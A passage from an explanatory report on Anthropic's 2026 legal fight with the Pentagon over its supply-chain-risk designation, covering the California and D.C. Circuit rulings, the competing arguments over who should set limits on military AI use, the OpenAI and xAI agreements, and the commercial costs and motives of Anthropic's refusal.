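Anthropic sued in California and Washington on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures while the California case continued. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

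The final rulings also went in opposite directions, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
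| Practical effect | Agencies may not carry out the wider ban | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its original argument that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still said it couldn't trust the company, but based this heavily on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin ruled that the measures were retaliation for protected speech and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

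The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic was manipulating the product by training Claude not to do certain things (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions," but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also relied on Anthropic's ability to supply altered models in the future (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

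Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

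On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied in November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by early December.

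### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's position does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Its best argument runs as follows:

1. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic.
2. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" have unclear edges, so somebody has to interpret them in particular cases.
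3. If the supplier has a say in that interpretation, commanders can't be sure that they may use a tool when they need it.
4. The military should therefore accept only the limits that the law sets.

As an example of the third point, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If a ship's crew faced more incoming drones than people could track, they might have seconds to let software choose the targets, and no time to call. A supplier with different politics could also use this kind of power to obstruct an operation that most Americans supported.

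Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

Anthropic denies wanting any role in operational decisions and says its exceptions cover only broad areas of use. The record before Lin contained no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the military should not depend on a vendor's terms, that is a good reason to decline a contract containing them, but a poor reason to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude for payroll, as Hegseth's announcement did.

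The narrower ban that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend, because contractors' work becomes part of military systems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November 20 CNBC interview in which Michael said Anthropic's terms prevented contractors from using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic describes, possibly because contractors who buy the commercial version have to accept its stricter usage policy.

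The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the short run, and the dispute was mainly over who sets the limits. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei called on Congress to set formal limits because the technology is moving faster than the law. He does not claim that companies should decide permanently. Until Congress acts, his refusal fills a gap in the law, but voters can't hold him accountable for it.

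### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The surveillance clause also referred to existing law. xAI had reportedly accepted a lawful-use standard for classified work earlier that week.

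After heavy criticism, Sam Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." Within days, OpenAI announced additional language that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. It also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before using its models. The ban on autonomous weapons still depended on what the law and Pentagon policies required.

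OpenAI said it would keep more technical control than Anthropic had by running its models only in the cloud, using its own safety filters and involving security-cleared employees. These measures might help OpenAI notice a breach, though filters can't easily distinguish lawful searches from unlawful ones. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He apologized for the memo in March.

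Anthropic's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from using AI in ways the company objected to, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. But the publicity around the refusal may have helped OpenAI get a stricter surveillance clause. OpenAI reached its first agreement in private and strengthened it only after the public had compared the two companies.

### What refusing cost and what it earned

The contract was small for Anthropic, worth at most $100 million a year when the company had put its run-rate revenue at $14 billion earlier in February. Government agencies still provide less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

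Hegseth's threat against contractors could have cost Anthropic far more. The company told the court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

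Lin's injunction prevented much of this damage, and the size of the remaining losses is uncertain. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate, not an amount set by a court. The Pentagon was also slow to replace Claude. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

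The government has other ways to hurt an AI developer. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Mint does not connect them to the Pentagon dispute, but a developer deciding whether to refuse the government has to consider such powers.

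Anthropic also gained customers by refusing. Claude's app reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States the weekend after the ultimatum expired. It had been climbing since Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, so the dispute doesn't explain the whole rise. Many people who download a free app never pay for it.

Anthropic's revenue grew enormously over the rest of the year. Government lawyers cited the growth as evidence that the designation had done no harm, but Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had been in force at the time. It would also be careless to credit the growth to the refusal, since businesses had many other reasons to buy Anthropic's products.

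The effect on recruitment is even harder to measure. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in a brief to Lin's court, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in Washington. Anthropic competes to hire people like them, but their support doesn't show that they would join the company.

Investors were evidently willing to accept the risk. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, while the designation was still in force, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day.

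### Principle and reputation

Amodei backed these limits himself, so no safety team had to persuade or overrule him. At Meta, by contrast, staff who wanted limits on companion chatbots depended on executives who could refuse. Anthropic's board could have replaced Amodei if it had wanted the Pentagon's business enough, but there is no public sign that it tried.

There is good evidence that he acted partly from conviction. He defended the same two limits in private emails before the dispute became public, when doing so could not have improved Anthropic's public image. He also knew about Hegseth's threats when he refused. If Anthropic had only wanted to appear principled, it could have accepted terms like OpenAI's and said it had protected its values.

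The commercial explanation is also plausible. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and many of its employees joined for that reason. Once the dispute was public, giving in would have damaged that reputation. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions on military use, and it dropped its pledge to pause the same day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. A long pause could have cost it much more than losing the Pentagon contract.

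Refusing could have made commercial sense, as a rough calculation with an invented probability and ban cost shows. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 20 percent chance that the full ban would survive in court and cost it $3 billion in a year. Adding $100 million for the lost contract, the expected cost of refusing was $700 million, or 5 percent of its run-rate revenue at the time. Refusing would have made financial sense if giving in was likely to drive away more than 5 percent of its business. A loss of that size is easy to imagine for a company whose customers and staff could move to a rival.

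Principle and reputation probably reinforced each other. Amodei's public commitments made it harder for Anthropic to retreat, and giving up a contract made the company's reputation more credible. It is therefore unclear whether Amodei would keep a limit that threatened half of Anthropic's revenue and attracted no public sympathy.

Other developers may now find it harder to refuse the Pentagon's demands. In February Anthropic could reasonably expect the courts to reject an unprecedented designation, and Lin did reject it. But unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the September ruling, the next company will know that the Pentagon can lawfully exclude it from military supply chains for keeping restrictions it considers essential.
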